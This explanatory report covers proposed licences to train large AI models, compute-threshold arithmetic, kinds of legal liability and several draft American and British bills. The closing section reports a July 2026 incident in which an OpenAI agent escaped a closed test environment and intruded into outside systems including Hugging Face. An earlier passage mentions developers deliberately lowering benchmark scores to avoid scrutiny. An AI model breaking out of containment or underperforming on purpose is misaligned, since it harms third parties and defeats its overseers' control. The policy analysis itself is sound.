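# Licences for large AI training runs and legal liability for building superintelligence

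## What a licence to train is, and how training compute is measured

A licence to train is permission from a public authority that a company must hold before it starts training an AI model above a given size. Governments already require this kind of permission for nuclear power stations and clinical trials, where the operator must describe its plans and get official approval before it begins. No law in force in Britain, the United States or the European Union requires AI developers to hold such a licence. Several draft laws would, and some recent bills would go further and make it a crime to build superintelligence. Each bill defines superintelligence differently, but it roughly means AI that exceeds human ability across most domains or that could overpower human authorities. The laws passed so far require less, mostly reports, published safety plans and audits.

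### The ladder of controls

Legal controls on AI development differ mainly in how much a developer may lawfully do without someone else's prior approval. They range from reporting requirements, the least restrictive, to prohibition.

Under a reporting duty, the developer acts first and only has to tell the government. The EU's AI Act imposes such a duty for the largest general-purpose models. A company whose model passes 10^25 operations of training compute must notify the European Commission (Erben, Negele and colleagues, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2025), but it need not wait for a reply before carrying on. To back this duty, the Commission can demand information, test a model or order its recall, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations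 for providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2025).

Registration also requires a developer to be on a register before it may lawfully operate. Gillian Hadfield and colleagues proposed a national registry for large AI models in 2023. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) collects this and many other early proposals. The developer still starts the process by filing its details, and a registrar normally checks that the entry is complete, not that the model is safe.

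An audit duty requires the developer to hire an independent auditor and open its records, but work on the model can continue during the audit. Illinois has enacted the first American requirement of this kind, an annual third-party audit for large-scale models, according to Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*.

Approval before release is the lowest step at which the developer has to stop. It may train the model, but must then submit it and wait for the authority's approval before releasing it. The nearest American example is a bill before the U.S. Senate, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would require developers to put advanced systems through a Department of Energy evaluation programme before deploying them. Something similar may already happen without a statute. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, asserts that the Trump administration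 regularly prevents releases of frontier models on criteria it has not specified. So far ARI is the only source for this claim, and such conduct would be unusual for an administration that CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes in *Toward a Federal Framework* as consistently deregulatory.

Under a licence to train, the developer must apply to the authority and get its approval before training starts. Two drafts take this form: the Responsible Advanced AI Act, a model law for the United States, and a scheme of three licences from ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence. Brookings also proposes a government licence for every frontier model, but it would base the licence on audits of models, so the proposal looks closer to approval before release.

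Prohibition is the top step of the ladder, where no application can succeed and the developer cannot lawfully start. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose this in the United States. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, provides for up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The proposal also combines two steps of the ladder, because it would pause other advanced development until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models.

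### Training, weights and FLOP

The AI models these laws concern are very large collections of numbers, called parameters or weights, with instructions for combining them. Training sets these numbers. The developer feeds in text as a stream of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts each token from the ones before it, a calculation called the forward pass. In the backward pass, software works back from the error to find how each weight should change to make the prediction slightly better. The software then adjusts the weights slightly. Training repeats these steps over many trillions of tokens, and the final weights contain what the model has learned.

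Training produces a file of model weights. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model, and a developer that has published the weights cannot recall them. This is the main argument for placing the legal control before training rather than before release. There is little worth stealing until a run is well advanced, and a rule about release does not govern how a company uses a model internally. The drawback is that the authority must judge a company and its plan before anybody knows what the model can do. Pistillo and colleagues note that abilities can appear abruptly as developers use more compute.

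The law needs a unit of size to define which training runs require permission. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of these operations in a run, while chip speed is measured in FLOP per second. Pistillo and colleagues compare training compute to the distance a car has covered and chip speed to how fast the car is travelling. A slow cluster of chips can therefore reach a threshold of 10^26 FLOP just as a fast one can, but it takes longer.

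For a language model there is a simple way to estimate the total in advance:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Erben and colleagues explain where the six comes from. The forward pass costs about two operations per parameter for each token (in effect one multiplication and one addition), and the backward pass costs about twice as much, which adds four. Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

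6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This run's compute is 3.6 times the EU's threshold of 10^25 but well below 10^26, the figure in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI (since revoked) and in California's SB 1047 (vetoed). The formula omits a small part of the arithmetic. For Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model of almost exactly this size, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 from the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a gap of about 6%.

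A model's total parameter count can overstate its training compute, because only the parameters used for each token enter the calculation. Many models now use a "mixture of experts" design, which activates a small part of the network at a time. A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, would need only 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP for the same 15 trillion tokens. It would fall below the European threshold despite having more parameters than the 400-billion-parameter model.

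The other method starts from the hardware. Multiply the number of chips by the peak speed of each, by the share of that speed the run actually achieves, and by the running time in seconds. Nvidia's H100, a standard training chip of recent years, has a peak close to 10^15 FLOP per second in the common 16-bit format, and training runs typically achieve between 20% and 60% of the peak, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. So 20,000 such chips at 40% give

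20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^18 FLOP per second

and at that rate the cluster reaches 10^26 FLOP in 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days. It reaches 10^25 in about 14.5 days, and it would finish the 400-billion-parameter run in 52. Utilisation matters a good deal: at 20% the 145 days become 289, and at 60% they become 96. So does scale. The AI company xAI had a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Memphis by July 2024, and at 40% a cluster of that size does 10^26 operations in 29 days. An authority that first hears of a run when it begins may have only weeks to act.

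Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulators. Companies guard a model's architecture and training set size more closely than their chip use, and a cloud provider can partly confirm the chip use from outside. Where outsiders have had to guess some of the inputs, the two methods have usually agreed, differing by a factor of two at most. That margin is acceptable for research but wide for a run near a legal threshold.

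Neither formula specifies which operations to count. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long first phase on general text, and leave out later fine-tuning on narrower material. The AI Act counts "cumulative" compute, and the European Commission has specified what that includes. If a developer generates 100 private samples of synthetic data and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. It need not count safety testing, failed experiments, or the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs it uses to teach a smaller one. If it merges existing models into one, it must count the compute used to produce all the merged weights, so ten models of 10^25 FLOP each make 10^26. Erben and colleagues had recommended counting only the largest of the ten, which would give a total ten times smaller. That difference is more than enough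 to determine whether a law applies. The Commission also accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%.

### Why lawmakers count compute

A licence to train is granted before the model exists, so it cannot depend on testing the model for dangerous abilities. It can depend on training compute, which the developer can calculate from its plans before spending the money and an official can check afterwards against chips and running time. Compute tends to rise with ability, and a developer at the frontier cannot easily cut it without getting a worse model. It is also expensive, so a high threshold does not affect universities and small companies. The final version of SB 1047 explicitly limited its coverage to models whose training compute cost more than $100 million. Erben and colleagues think a threshold works best if it covers only the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

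Still, training compute is a proxy, and in some cases a poor one. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind protein-structure system that changed parts of biochemistry, needed only a few weeks of training on 16 specialised chips. Biden's order tried to cover such systems with a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Additions after the main run that use little compute, such as fine-tuning or access to software tools, can greatly raise a model's abilities. Newer "reasoning" models also gain some of their abilities from computation they do while answering, which training compute does not include. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), published by Cohere, an AI developer with an interest in the outcome, argues that more training compute does not necessarily mean more risk. And as algorithms improve, a fixed threshold covers a different kind of model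 each year.

Defenders of thresholds concede most of this. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk, less direct than measured abilities, and advises against basing high-stakes decisions directly on it. Pistillo and colleagues want to use it as a filter that selects models for closer examination. How much the imprecision matters depends on what the threshold triggers. If a reporting threshold catches a harmless model, its developer has to fill in a form. If a licence threshold catches one, a company's largest project has to wait for official approval, and under a criminal statute somebody might go to prison for crossing a threshold that only loosely tracks danger. A licensing law can reduce this problem by using the threshold to determine who must apply and other evidence to decide whether to grant the licence.

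Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating large developers as companies instead of regulating particular models. This avoids arguments about which operations belong to which model, but the law would still need a test of which companies are large.

### Kinds of liability and kinds of fault

A company that breaks one of these laws can face three kinds of liability, and one accident can lead to all of them. Criminal liability means that the state prosecutes and a court may impose a fine or a prison sentence, normally only after proof beyond reasonable doubt. Regulatory liability means that an agency uses its own powers to fine the company, order it to stop or withdraw its licence. The standard of proof is usually lower than in a criminal case, and the company can generally appeal to a court. Civil liability means that someone who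 has suffered harm sues for compensation, and the state need not be a party.

Laws also differ in the state of mind they require, which lawyers call the mental element. Suppose a statute forbids training above 10^26 FLOP without a licence, and a developer's run exceeds that limit.

- The developer acted with intention if passing the threshold was its purpose.
- It acted with knowledge if it had some other purpose but was aware that the run would pass the threshold.
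- It was reckless if it took an unjustified risk of passing it. Many laws require that the person was aware of the risk, but some do not.
- It was negligent if it failed to take the care that a reasonable developer would have taken, for instance because nobody did the multiplication.
- Under strict liability none of this matters, and passing the threshold is enough.

The margin of error in the estimates makes the choice a practical one. A developer that honestly predicts 0.9 × 10^26, and is wrong by 30%, ends at 1.17 × 10^26. It has broken a strict rule, though it intended nothing of the kind. (How courts would apply these terms to superintelligence, which nobody can calculate in advance, is a harder matter.)

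In civil cases, the usual dispute is whether negligence or strict liability should apply. Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which examined how private law in England and Wales applies to AI, found that both can apply to AI. A doctor or an auditor who relies on AI without reasonable skill and care may be negligent, while product liability rules may apply regardless of fault.

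### From model law to enacted law

Texts about AI carry names such as "Act" and "Bill" long before they are binding. A model law is a text that an advocacy group or academics write in the hope that a legislator will adopt it. It has no official standing. A discussion draft comes from legislators, who publish it for comment before formally introducing it. The Great American AI Act, which would require third-party audits, is a bipartisan discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) dates it to early June 2026. The Sanders–Casar ban was at a similarly early stage on 3 September 2026, when its sponsors announced it as "forthcoming legislation" in the press release *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders).

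In Britain, a member of either house who is not a minister can introduce a private member's bill. Few become law, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *New Private Members Bill on AI in the public sector*, though they can put pressure on a government. They get little parliamentary time and usually need government support to pass. ControlAI's *UK ASI Security Bill* was still the organisation's own draft in May 2026. It became a private member's bill when the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it on 8 September, and the wording of the two versions may differ. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported on the day the bill was introduced that the government would not support it.

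Bills introduced in the US Congress go to a committee, and most never leave it. Senator Josh Hawley's evaluation bill went to the Senate's commerce committee on 29 September 2025 and had received no floor debate by June 2026, according to LegisLetter's tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current two-year Congress ends in January 2027.

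A bill that passes both houses may still not become law. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, and the governor vetoed it. An executive order takes effect without a vote, but the next president can cancel it, as Donald Trump did with Biden's on his first day back in office. An enacted law has completed the whole process, but its duties may start later. The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its rules for general-purpose models began to apply a year later, and the Commission could not fine anyone under them until August 2026.

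## Two draft licensing systems: the Responsible Advanced AI Act and ControlAI's three licences

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain scale of ability, with the power to revoke the licence of a company that broke its safety standards. Two months later Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), some of whom worked for OpenAI or Google DeepMind, made a longer argument for the idea in *Frontier AI Regulation*. The paper argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that safeguards on a released model are hard to make secure, and that copies spread. It called for safety standards, registration and some means of enforcement, and considered licences as one such means. In September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a one-page framework under which an independent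 body would license developers of advanced general-purpose models. Green-Lowe, the director of the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, pointed out in 2025 that the senators had never turned it into a bill.

None of this specified what a company had to file or how an official should decide. A table from the Future of Life Institute (2023), a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, goes slightly further by separating duties at training from duties at deployment. A model with early signs of dangerous abilities would need national registration at the first stage and government safety audits at the second. The Center for AI Policy then drafted a full statute.

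### Risk tiers in the 2024 model law

The Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) first appeared online on 11 March 2024, and the group launched it publicly on 9 April. The draft had no sponsor in Congress, according to a Politico Pro report relayed in *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a forum post about the launch. The blogger Zvi's section-by-section reading of the draft in *RTFB* (2024) shows how a licence to train might work in practice.

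The draft sorts AI models into four tiers.

- A low-concern model used less than 10^24 FLOP in its final training run. Its developer has no duties.
- A medium-concern model used at least 10^24 FLOP and meets no higher test. Its developer must register the training plan in advance and test the model every month.
- A high-concern model has at least one ability that could pose a major security risk, or has abilities "at or very near the frontier of AI development". Its developer needs permits.
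- For extremely high-concern models, a new agency would write the definition within 12 months of the law passing and the conditions for deployment within 30.

The 10^24 threshold is low. A language model trained on 15 trillion tokens would reach it at about 11 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a single good chip. The cluster of 20,000 H100s in the earlier example would pass it in about 35 hours. Zvi supports most of the draft's approach but would have set the threshold higher. However, the draft counts only the final training run, so it leaves out much of the compute that the European Commission includes.

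The figure is also only a starting value. According to LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, this method is attractive because Congress sets a first definition with the authority of a statute, and an agency then issues a more technical one and keeps it up to date. In this draft, though, the updates would mostly make the rules stricter. The agency must check every September whether its high-concern thresholds are adequate, but Zvi notes that it has no matching duty to relax a threshold that has become unnecessary. A commenter on *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, a forum copy of Zvi's review, calls the rulemaking section a one-way ratchet, because the agency could tighten its rules almost freely but would have to make formal findings to loosen them. A court could set aside a stricter definition only on "clear and convincing evidence" that the agency had exceeded its authority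 or that setting the definition aside would pose no major security risk.

Registration for a medium-concern model covers who is training it, where and why, and the most compute they will use. It also covers the model's final benchmark scores, which is odd because registration comes before training. If the model scores 80% or more on any of the agency's chosen benchmarks in a monthly test, it moves into the high-concern tier, and the developer must report the score and stop training. Monthly testing suits slow runs, but a cluster of 100,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP between two tests. The frontier test partly closes this gap, since a company planning such a run would presumably need a permit from the start.

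### Four permits and a panel of judges

A developer of a high-concern model would need four separate permits, which Zvi describes as follows.

| Permit | What one permit covers | Main things officials assess |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One particular collection of chips. Substantial additions need a new permit. | Checks on customers, cybersecurity, protection against physical theft |
| Training | One system, with the features declared in advance | Predicted abilities, reasons for thinking them safe, compute budget, plan for halting |
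| Model weights | Possession of one set of weights | Protection against theft, control of access, how dangerous the weights are |
| Deployment | One final version of a model, for one set of users | Evidence that the model is aligned, traceability, means of shutdown, usefulness for weapons or hacking |

To get a training permit, an applicant has to state the highest level of ability it intends the model to reach and explain why that level is safe. It also needs a theory that predicts how the model's abilities will develop, and a plan for what to do if the theory turns out wrong, up to a full halt and a report to the government. The application also covers the compute budget, the timetable, how the applicant will prevent the model from escaping during training and detect intruders, and who will receive which information during the run.

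Officials would then score the application, and would also score the applicant on its insurance, its plan for reporting incidents, its record of forecasting abilities correctly, and its resources and reputation. The draft sets no passing score and leaves the agency to write the scoring rules after the law passes, so nobody can tell from it which real training runs would have gone ahead. Zvi likes the list of subjects but wants more of them to be fixed requirements. Under the draft, a company might assemble an expensive cluster before learning whether it scored high enough.

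Three "AI Judges", who are human officials, would decide each application. The agency would draw each panel at random and give it private technical evaluators. The panel would have 60 days to approve the application, refuse it, attach conditions or ask for changes. The example run of 400 billion parameters takes 52 days on 20,000 H100s, so the review could take longer than the training. A company that loses could go to a standing appeal board, which may reconsider the case from the beginning, and then to the courts. Zvi thinks these appeals guard against the wrong mistake. Criminal defendants get several chances because the worst mistake a court can make is to convict an innocent person, but here the worst mistake would be to approve a dangerous model. However, Jules Robins, a reader whose comments Zvi prints, notes that a second official inside the agency would have standing to challenge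 its head for being too lax.

Some systems qualify for a fast track, which requires a form of less than two pages. They include self-driving cars, weather forecasting, fraud detection, search engines and image generators. In a *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, Green-Lowe told the draft's critics that it "explicitly exempts" benign systems such as weather models, though on Zvi's reading their makers still have to fill in a form. Robins argues that the fast track leaves a loophole, because the best way to predict supply and demand might be to model the whole world, and a developer could train a very capable system while describing it as something modest.

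For the extremely high-concern tier, the agency would have to consider whether the developer has mathematical proof that the system is aligned, and whether the system is inherently unable to replicate itself or help with weapons of mass destruction. Zvi doubts that any system worth placing in this tier could pass. If he is right, the permit system would effectively ban systems in this tier, and the draft lets the agency decide where the tier begins.

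### The agency's powers and the prison terms

The president would appoint the head of the new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, subject to Senate confirmation. Senior staff could not own AI stocks or have worked at a frontier developer in the previous three years. The agency would also track high-performance AI hardware. In an emergency arising from an AI-related security risk, the president could suspend permits, stop AI projects, seize model weights, restrict access to hardware or declare a general moratorium. A declaration would last up to a year, and anything longer would need congressional approval. According to Green-Lowe's letter, emergency powers would lapse after two months without presidential approval. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission who now works at the Abundance Institute, had said six months.

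The criminal penalties mostly depend on knowledge or defiance. A person commits a felony, with 10 to 25 years in prison, by training a model after the agency has refused a permit, knowingly breaking the conditions of a permit, lying on an application or ignoring an emergency order. Using or improving a frontier model without ever having applied is only a misdemeanour, with six months to a year. Zvi dislikes the incentive this creates, and he seems right to. A developer that expects a refusal risks far less prison time by never applying. Deliberately lowering a model's benchmark score to escape scrutiny is also a misdemeanour, although it could keep the model out of the permit system altogether. (The draft adds strict civil liability for harm as well.)

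### The Center's retreat from licensing training

The Center rewrote the draft a year later as the Responsible AI Act of 2025. The new version exempts developers that spend less than $1 billion on training and requires an independent audit before a deployment permit, according to the Center for AI Policy (2025). A new federal office would review the audit and could demand more safeguards before granting the permit. Requiring approval before release is a step below requiring a licence to train. Green-Lowe says the group wanted a more "Republican-friendly" scheme with more private auditors and less bureaucracy. Even so, the Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) calls the text "relatively ambitious" compared with what Congress was then discussing. Green-Lowe also warned donors that the Center would have to close within 30 days unless it found new money.

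### ControlAI's three licences

ControlAI's 2025 brief, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, keeps the control at the training stage. It is much shorter than the Center's draft and outlines a law without drafting its clauses. It proposes turning national AI safety institutes, which advise governments and test models, into regulators that issue three licences.

The training licence applies to runs above 10^25 FLOP. European law also places duties on developers of models that size, but it does not require them to get permission before training. The applicant must present a plan for managing risks, including procedures for shutting down a model whose risks are unacceptable. The compute licence applies to cloud companies and data centres with hardware faster than 10^17 FLOP per second, which would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are. The application licence applies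 to anyone who builds a product on a licensed model. Approval is automatic if the product adds no significant ability. ControlAI's American version also requires these developers to declare the product's purpose and sector, so that a company cannot get a general-purpose model approved for one narrow use and then sell it for everything else.

The regulator would also enforce four prohibitions, even on models below the thresholds: no AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, no AI without a safety case (a reasoned argument that it will not use its dangerous abilities), no AI that can break out of its designated environment, and no AI that improves or develops other AI. Read literally, the last prohibition would forbid the common practice of using a large model's outputs to train a smaller one. The American version states the safety-case rule backwards, so that developers may build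 a system only if nobody can make a safety case for it. This is obviously a slip, but a statute would need much tighter wording than the brief has.

The international version of the brief mentions loss of licence, deletion of the AI system and criminal prosecution as penalties for breaches. The American and British versions leave that sentence out. A developer below every threshold has no licence to lose, so without deletion or prosecution the regulator would have little to threaten it with. ControlAI later drafted a British bill with more exact rules.

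The national versions of ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* differ mostly in the regulator's structure. The British version places it under the science ministry. The American version recommends a commission funded by industry fees and divided almost evenly between the two parties, as the Securities and Exchange Commission is. In both, a board of experts would set the thresholds and could order a model's shutdown.

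### What 10^17 FLOP per second would catch

The threshold for the compute licence is very low compared with the one for training. At about 10^15 FLOP per second each, 100 H100s reach the limit. At 40% of their peak speed, those 100 chips would need almost eight years to do a run that requires a training licence:

100 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^16 FLOP per second

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^16) = 2.5 × 10^8 seconds, or about 7.9 years

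No company would train a frontier model this way. To finish in 90 days, it would need about 3,200 chips, 32 times the number at which the compute licence begins to apply. President Biden's executive order also set a threshold for computing clusters, but it was 10^20 FLOP per second, a thousand times higher than the compute licence's, and crossing it required only a report.

A single rack of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would need a licence, because its 72 chips have a combined peak of about 1.8 × 10^17 operations per second in the 16-bit format. The rule would therefore cover university departments, hospital research groups and small cloud firms that have no plans to build anything like a frontier model.

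Still, one reason to want a low threshold is that a developer could try to avoid a higher one by splitting a run between sites. Eighty clusters of 99 chips, each just under ControlAI's limit, would together reach 10^25 FLOP in about five weeks if they worked as efficiently as one cluster. Data moves slowly between distant sites, so they would be less efficient, and Zvi expects training of this kind to remain very inefficient for some time. But even at a tenth of the speed, the run would take about a year, compared with about eight years for a single cluster at the limit.

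Small clusters also have worrying uses well short of frontier training. A hundred H100s can do 10^23 operations, the Biden order's threshold for biological models, in 29 days. The same chips can also run a finished model. Generating one token takes about two operations per parameter, so even at 10% of peak speed they could produce about 12,500 tokens per second from a stolen model with 400 billion parameters, enough for several hundred conversations at once.

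A government might also want only to know where the chips are. The Center for AI Policy's 2025 draft has a rule at almost the same scale, requiring wholesalers to report sales of 100 or more specialised AI chips in a quarter. Green-Lowe says this would help officials see who is accumulating chips and would make it possible to pause AI development later, though the Center was not calling for a pause. Getting reports from a few wholesalers is far less burdensome than licensing every operator. For most of the purposes above, registration and customer checks at 10^17 would probably be enough, with a full licence reserved for clusters that could finish a large run within a year.

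### Capture, favouritism and open models

Supporters of licensing start from the fact that American companies are now allowed to release a model no matter how dangerous it is, and that a fine afterwards does not undo a catastrophe. Critics mostly doubt that a licence would prevent a catastrophe, and worry about who would end up controlling the technology.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2023), computer scientists at Princeton, made both complaints in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argued that licensing can work while only a few rich companies can build powerful models, but fails once training is cheap enough for many people to do so. Meanwhile, licences protect the companies that already have them, and society comes to depend on a small number of models with the same weaknesses. Altman was among the first to ask for licences, which hurt the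 cause because his company was well ahead in 2023.

High thresholds address part of this. The $1 billion exemption in the Center's 2025 draft would spare small companies from applying. A temporary delay at the frontier could also be worth having even if cheaper developers catch up later. But thresholds do not stop large companies from shaping the rules. ARI notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation. The 2024 draft is especially vulnerable to the capture objection because it scores applicants on resources and reputation, and established companies have more of both. Zvi, though broadly sympathetic, thought this scoring could lead an administration to refuse Elon Musk a permit or to keep newcomers out.

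His worry about political favour looked speculative in 2024, but by August 2026 there was evidence that a government could favour or punish AI companies without any licensing law. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier AI Models* (Center for American Progress, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on 12 June, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release. A presidential order from early June had expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress is a liberal think tank that consistently opposes Donald Trump, and OpenAI agreed to the request, but these are specific, dated cases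 of a practice that ARI had asserted only in general terms.

Opponents of licensing can cite this episode as an example of what they fear, an administration controlling releases under criteria it has kept secret. Supporters can reply that a country without a licensing statute can still end up with something close to licensing, but without published rules, deadlines or appeals. The Center for American Progress makes the second argument and wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, subject to disclosure and court review. The Center for AI Policy's 60-day limit and appeal board would meet some of that demand, though its reputation score would not.

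Jeremy Howard (2023), a co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, wrote about a different kind of power, control of the full models, in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He argued that a general-purpose model is like a computer, because nobody can guarantee that people will never misuse it. He concluded that a regulator that insists on safety will let only a few companies and officials use the full models, while everyone else gets restricted products. He preferred to regulate harmful uses and leave development open.

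This objection to the 2024 draft is largely correct for models with published weights. The draft requires officials to weigh the benefits of open development fairly and to make no automatic decisions. But a deployment permit depends partly on the developer's ability to trace use, keep the model out of countries with inadequate laws, prevent dangerous modifications and shut the model down. A developer that has published its weights can do none of this. Zvi counts failures on five of the original eight criteria and concludes that a high-concern open model would have to be illegal. He accepts this because he thinks such models are too dangerous to publish. Green-Lowe replies that open projects would pay no application fees and would get fair treatment, but this does not address their inability to meet the criteria. Supporters of the permit system have to either defend the loss of the most capable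 open models or relax the criteria for them.

Officials would also need to understand what they were approving. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) questions whether governments have the technical standards and staff to make licensing, disclosure, registration and auditing work. The Center's 2024 draft would let the agency hire faster than usual and pay 150% of the normal base salary in many posts. However, the people who know most about training frontier models work for the companies that train them, and the three-year rule, which guards against regulatory capture, would keep them out of the senior jobs. Private auditors, the Center's later solution, ease the shortage of expertise but bring back the conflict of interest if the developer pays them.

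### Aircraft, medicines and reactors

Supporters of licensing often reply that governments already license dangerous technologies, despite imperfect officials and powerful companies, and that few people would want to end that licensing. The comparison is useful, but existing licensing systems apply their controls at different stages.

An American aircraft maker needs approval for its design and its production, and a certificate of airworthiness for each aircraft, but it may first build and fly prototypes under experimental permission. A drug company can invent a molecule and test it on animals without approval of the drug, but it must submit a plan before it gives the drug to people. The trial may start after 30 days unless the Food and Drug Administration objects, and the company needs a further approval to sell the drug. The rules for reactors are stricter, since the operator needs permission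 before it builds the plant and again before it runs it.

Whether AI is more like medicine or a reactor depends on when a model becomes dangerous. If nearly all the harm comes after release, AI resembles medicine, and approval before release should be enough. If a model could escape, be stolen or cause damage inside the company during training, AI is closer to a reactor. The Center's 2024 draft, with its plan for preventing escape during training, follows the reactor comparison, while the 2025 draft follows the medicine one.

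Aircraft and drug regulators also have better tests. Engineers can load a wing until it breaks, and a drug trial can compare patients who took the drug with patients who did not. Under the 2024 draft, the regulator would have to judge an AI model that does not exist yet, relying on the applicant's own theory of what it will be able to do. A defender of the draft could answer that American aircraft certification began in the 1920s, long before modern standards, and that regulators learned much from accidents. That answer is weaker for AI, because the argument for licensing is that the first serious accident might be too large to learn from.

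Even regulators with long experience depend on industry. The American aviation regulator delegated much of the work of certifying the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. Two of the aircraft later crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

One commenter under *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived* says that the Food and Drug Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped nearly all progress in their fields, and that a similar agency would do the same to AI. The commenter wants that outcome because they fear AI will cause human extinction, and contrasts America with France, which "didn't have the NRC" and built a good nuclear industry. But France had its own nuclear safety authority, which licensed more than fifty reactors. A state-owned utility built them to a few standard designs, so the authority did not have to judge each one as a new design.

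## A state testing body with a right to the model: the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which is still a proposal. It would let companies train any model they like but give the Department of Energy a right to obtain and test the largest ones. This avoids a problem with the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft, under which officials would have to judge a model before anyone had trained it. Congress would then use the test results to decide on permanent rules.

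### Which models, and what their developers owe

The bill before the U.S. Senate covers any AI system whose training used more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Because integer operations count, a developer could not stay below the threshold by doing part of the arithmetic in whole numbers. The bill does not specify which stages of training count. If a developer used 0.8 × 10^26 operations on its main run and another 0.3 × 10^26 on fine-tuning and synthetic data, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26, but the developer could not tell from the text whether the law applied to it.

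The Secretary of Energy may propose a new definition, but it takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. The Center's draft, by contrast, let its agency tighten thresholds almost freely. Requiring Congress's approval protects developers from an overzealous agency, but it also means that a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would stay outside the programme until Congress approved a lower threshold.

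A covered developer must take part in the programme and, on request, give the Secretary whatever is needed to run it. The bill mentions the system's code, training data, weights, software implementation, and details of its training and architecture. It sets no deadline for answering a request and no procedure for contesting one. It also doesn't explicitly require developers to register their models, so the department might have to learn about a model from the press before it could request anything.

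Nobody may deploy a covered system without meeting these duties, but the bill does not require the system to pass a test or the developer to get approval before release. The programme must give the developer a formal report on the risks it finds, and the developer could release the model the day after reading an alarming report. Still, an official who wanted to delay a release could keep requesting materials, because deployment is unlawful while the developer is refusing a valid request. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog commentary, calls the bill a de facto regulatory scheme for a similar reason and expects active regulation to follow.

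### A million dollars a day

A developer that withholds materials, or deploys a system without complying, faces a fine of at least $1,000,000 for each day of the violation. For 60 days of unlawful deployment, the minimum is

60 × $1,000,000 = $60 million

The bill sets no maximum fine. A $60 million fine is 12% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, but 0.12% for one with $50 billion. The larger company might prefer to pay the minimum rather than delay a profitable model. The European Union's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would cost that company $1.5 billion.

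The penalty clause also does not require intent or negligence, so an honest mistake in counting operations might be enough for a fine. A developer that both refuses a request and releases the model breaks two separate rules, but it is unclear from the text whether the minimum fine then doubles to $2 million a day.

### Training and internal use

The bill defines deployment as giving access to a system outside the developer's custody, which includes selling it or publishing its weights. Using it inside the company does not count. A developer could therefore train a model with 10^27 operations and set thousands of copies to work on its own research without anyone's approval. In the earlier comparison, the bill treats AI like a medicine and does little about the dangers it shares with a reactor.

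In July 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by using software) escaped from a closed test environment and broke into outside systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). These included the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agent used two OpenAI models, one of them an unreleased prototype, and OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off for the test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI identified itself as the source on 21 July. The bill's ban on deployment would not have stopped OpenAI from running the prototype. The bill also defines an "adverse AI incident" at length but does not require developers to report one.

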